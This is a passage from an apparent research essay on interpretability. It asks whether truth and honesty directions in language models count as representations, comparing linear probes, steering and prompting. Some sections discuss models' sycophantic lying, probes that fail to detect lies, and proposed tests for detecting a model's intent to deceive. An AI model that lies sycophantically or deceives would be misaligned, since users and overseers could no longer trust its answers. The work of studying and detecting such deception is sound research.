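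The population methods did a little better. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few components, some matched two important signals: the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses recovered the chip's hierarchy, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

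A chip is a harsh test because engineers designed it with little redundancy, and three games are a poor sample of what it can do. But missing data can't explain the failure, since Jonas and Kording could record and alter everything. Researchers have the same complete access to language models, so access doesn't guarantee that they will find the right explanation. Methods from both views fell short. Lesioning single parts led to false conclusions about their functions, and the population analysis found real signals but didn't explain how the chip used them.

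### What a truth direction tracks

Truthfulness is a good test case because Zou and colleagues made it central to representation engineering, and many researchers have since studied it. It differs from honesty, since a statement is true or false whoever makes it, while honesty concerns whether a speaker asserts what it takes to be true. He and colleagues draw the same distinction when they ask how a model represents the true state of the world and how it represents the intention to deceive.

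In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones at every layer of four open models. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. On negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, because they consistently ranked false statements above true ones.

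Two overlapping directions can produce this reversal. Let the first coordinate of an activation be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let the second be +2 for true and −2 for false in affirmative sentences, with the signs reversed in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will point along (1, 2). It scores a true affirmative statement 1 + 4 = 5, but it scores a true negated one 1 − 4 = −3 and a false negated one 3. If the coordinates had sizes 2 and 1 instead, the probe would point along (2, 1) and score the true negated statement 4 − 1 = 3, which has the correct sign. Poulis and colleagues found a similar change in Llama. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10 percent, but by the middle layers the general one accounted for more.

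The middle layers are therefore better candidates for representing truth, at least for simple facts. The directions were much less reliable when the model had to calculate and store intermediate results, as in counting cities or doing multi-step sums. They also changed when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness.

Even a perfect score on simple facts leaves it uncertain what an activation pattern represents. Herrmann and Levinstein note that researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by most Westerners". More varied data can rule out some of these alternatives, as negation did for the early layers, but no dataset rules out all of them.

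The evidence is worse for honesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The probes transferred well among these but failed almost completely, scoring about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. The first is sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer because a user who claims expertise prefers another. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as the lie. The score on this second test fits neither a probe that tracks literal truth, which should score near 0, nor one that tracks the user's expectations, which should score near 1.

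Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on all of them. They take this to show that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones. But a classifier can combine specific directions into a general one that nothing in the model uses. Suppose that true and false statements about cities lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false sums at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe along (1, 1) gives every true statement 1 and every false one −1, even though the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that general directions may be mixtures of specific ones. Joint training therefore produces a useful detector but does not establish uniformity in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense.

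So the content condition is reasonably well met for the truth of simple factual statements, and not met for honesty in general.

### Error, absence and combination

Evaluability requires that the model itself can misrepresent something, which a probe's errors alone don't establish. When a truth probe gives a false statement a high score, either the model has represented the statement as true or the probe has misread the model. By Harding's criterion, the model has misrepresented the statement if later layers process it as though it were true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an artificial version by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who replaced activations that seemed to encode truth with ones that seemed to encode falsehood, then checked whether the model's own true-or-false judgments became less accurate. Such an experiment can show that the model treats the inserted state as a truth value.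 Showing that misrepresentation also occurs without intervention requires a further test of whether the model makes corresponding mistakes when its activation along the truth direction is naturally wrong. Truth plausibly meets the evaluability condition, but the evidence is incomplete.

None of these studies tests whether a truth direction can occur without its usual cause. In nearly all of them, the researcher records the activations at the end of a statement the model has just read, so the usual cause is present, as it is when a monkey is shown pictures of aeroplanes. Having the researcher add the direction doesn't count either, because the model has to produce the state itself. A better experiment would give the model a reason to deceive and check, before it writes its answer, for a signal that the answer it intends to give is false. Anthropic researchers found that Claude represents a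 country that a passage only implies, which suggests that models can produce other representations without their usual causes.

There is partial evidence that representations of truth combine systematically. From the middle layers on, probes trained on plain statements generalize to negated ones, and probes can learn the truth of conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany". In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to a range of models and found moderate coherence. But reading the truth of "A and B" from activations doesn't show that the model derived it from the truth of A and the truth of B. One could test this by reversing the representation of A alone and checking whether the represented truth value of "A and B" changes with it, and whether "A or B" responds differently.

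### Whether the model uses it

Mendozza and Søgaard report that steering along probe directions reliably changes behaviour, with the most encouraging results in individual attention heads. Ying and colleagues found much weaker effects when they steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93.

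The negative result may partly reflect the test, because the questions were purely factual while the general direction also contained variation related to sycophancy. The direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm. Still, the direction that worked best as a detector across domains was the wrong one to steer with. Most specific directions helped, but mainly where the model already favoured the right answer, and they seldom changed which answer it favoured.

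Ablation would be better evidence of necessity, but its results are hard to interpret when there are multiple decoders. Ying and colleagues erased the information that linear probes could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained new probes. The new probes for other kinds of truth still worked perfectly on their own domains. The model evidently has several partly overlapping signals, so it would prove little if removing one had no effect on behaviour.

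It is also harder to tell whether a model uses a representation of truth than one of grammar. Changing a noun from plural to singular should change the verb predictably. But a model that informs and one that deceives both need to represent what is true, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, and they will use that representation differently. This suggests a stricter test for an honesty direction. Steering along it should change whether the model asserts what it represents as true, but not what it represents as true, so readings from a good truth probe should stay the same. The gain on TruthfulQA that Zou and colleagues reported doesn't show which of these changed, because either change could raise the score.

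The use condition is therefore met in part for some specific truth directions. For a single, general honesty direction, it remains unproven.

### Steering compared with prompting

Tests of other concepts show how much a method's success at detecting a concept can differ from its success at controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

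| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LAT, the basic method of representation engineering | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but nearly the worst for steering. LAT did poorly at both, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to it because Wu and colleagues paired examples at random, whereas Zou and colleagues used matched pairs for honesty.

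Later results are mixed but mostly favour prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) weighs each method's intended effect against harm to language quality, abilities and safety, and finds that no current steering method beats prompting on this trade-off in either model tested. How well steering works depends heavily on the kind of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, while prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. One explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply detailed knowledge.

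Steering can also work on some inputs and fail on others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites 2024 research by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that worked on some inputs had little effect, or the opposite effect, on others. Steering one behaviour may also change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the rest in three models, and finds that the similarity between two directions explains at most 23 percent of these effects. Similarity can't fully explain them, because steering behaviour A sometimes strengthens B while steering B weakens A, and the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order.

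A direction may still represent something even if steering with it works less well than prompting. A prompt acts through everything the model has learned about following instructions, while a steering vector is usually the same at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering and finds that popular steering methods don't reproduce prompting's internal effects. When the vector's strength varied by token, steering compared well with prompting on AxBench, though prompting stayed ahead on complex instructions. So steering with the right direction sometimes fails because the strength is wrong at some tokens.

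Successful steering is also limited evidence that a direction is a representation. It shows that the model *can* respond to the direction, perhaps through pathways that are normally dormant, but not that it ordinarily does. Steering's unreliability across inputs and its side effects are a bigger problem for the claim, because they suggest that one vector often has no single, stable content for the rest of the network.

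### Labels in circuit research

Researchers who trace circuits usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model describe what those texts have in common. The label rests on a correlation, as a probe's does. A feature that responds to baseball in one collection of texts may respond to something else in another.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows how much the labels matter. In AxBench, features from sparse autoencoders had scored only 0.165 for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled such features by matching their activity to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept those that also seemed likely to affect the output. The new labels made steering far more effective, close to a standard fine-tuning method but still short of prompting. Part of the earlier failure therefore came from wrong labels on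 useful features. However, steering tests only what a feature promotes, and a feature that makes a model write about baseball does not necessarily detect baseball.

Circuit research is better placed to test the use condition because attribution graphs include the connections between features, which researchers can check in the original model. A connection can pass this check even when a feature's label is wrong, because the connection doesn't depend on the label. Connections can also show that a label is wrong. In the bracket-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, the signal that looks like nesting depth is an average over earlier tokens. A researcher with only a probe for nesting depth could have gotten good results on short lists and never thought to test the long ones on which the model fails.
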